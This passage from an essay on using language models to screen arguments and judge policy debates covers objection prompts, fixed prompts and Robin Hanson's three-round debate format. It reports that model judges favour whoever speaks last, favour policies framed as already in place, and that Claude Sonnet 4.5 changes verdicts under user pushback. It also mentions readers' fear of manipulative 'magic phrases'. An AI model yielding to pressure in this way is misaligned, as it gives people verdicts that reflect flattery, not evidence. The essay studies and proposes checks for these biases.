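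There is better evidence for asking a model for the strongest objection than for asking it for a grade, although no experiment seems to have compared the two directly. In Guo's check, the text of research papers supported most of the weaknesses that models had listed, even though the models' ratings varied enormously. The reader still has to open the post, and can't reject it just because the model raises an objection, since a model can find something to criticise in almost anything. A useful prompt might be: "Quote the passage where this argument is weakest, explain the problem in two sentences, and say whether the conclusion still holds."

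The reader should write the prompt before seeing any of the posts and use it for all twenty. The wording matters because chatbots tend to favour policies that the question describes as already in place. A fixed prompt stops the reader from asking friendlier questions about posts they welcome, though it doesn't remove this kind of bias. It has little downside, except that the reader can't tailor the question to an unusual post. Nobody seems to have measured how much a fixed prompt improves people's choices.

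Anyone who shows a verdict to other people should decide in advance how many times to ask and then report every answer. Readers learn almost nothing from a favourable verdict picked out of five, but they can learn a lot from seeing all five. The extra runs cost little, though they may not add much for one-word verdicts, because repeated runs usually give the same answer.

Sampling the rejected posts is the only one of these steps that can reveal what the filter missed, and it takes by far the most time. A second model could reduce the reading. In the earlier example, the filter rejected 886 arguments, 4 of them good. Suppose a model from another company is equally accurate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.34 with the first model's, as they did for judges from different model families in a test on product data. It would pass about 60 of the rejected arguments, roughly 2 of them good.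 Finding each good argument would then take about 7 hours of reading instead of 55. Both models would reject the other two good arguments, so the reader should still open a few of the posts that neither model passed.

### Debates judged over three rounds

In Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a procedure that gives people a chance to correct the model, which a single prompt does not. He thinks conventional wisdom about policy often conflicts with details that experts know, but that people accuse experts of political bias for pointing this out. Language models also tend to repeat the conventional wisdom unless somebody points out the conflict, even though they can supply many of the conflicting details.

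Two debaters first agree on a policy claim and a model to judge it. The debaters and the model each publish an opening position of under about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, perhaps within a day. The model responds to both and states its new position. The debaters reply twice more, and the model answers each time, ending with its verdict. Hanson expects three rounds to be enough for the model to address the conflicts. The debaters could also agree beforehand on a standard such as economic efficiency, to avoid arguing about values.

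Readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that models would be fair judges. One expected the debates to become a contest to find magic phrases that manipulate the model. Others disputed Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse models of political bias, pointing out that companies choose the models' data and safeguards. Another predicted that whoever spoke last would have a major advantage, because models seem quick to agree with the latest thing they are told. When a reader suggested that Hanson try debating Agnes or Bryan, he replied that Agnes doesn't debate policy and Bryan agrees with him too much.

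Some experimental evidence supports the worry that speaking last gives a debater an advantage. Older models judging debates chose the second speaker more often than the first, and swapping the order of legal arguments sometimes changed the winner. Hanson's draft reduces the problem by giving both debaters the same deadline, but one analysis still has to come first in the prompt. The organisers could run every round in both orders, preferably with several models.

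The repeated replies may be a bigger problem. In the legal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict far more often when a user replied to that verdict with an opposing argument than when it saw only the facts and the argument. Hanson wants the model to change its opening position when the evidence requires it, but a model that gives way to any reply would also change its position. The organisers could check for this by giving a fresh copy of the model the complete debate, with the earlier verdicts removed, and asking for a verdict. If the fresh copy reached a different one, the original judge might have been responding to pressure from the debaters.
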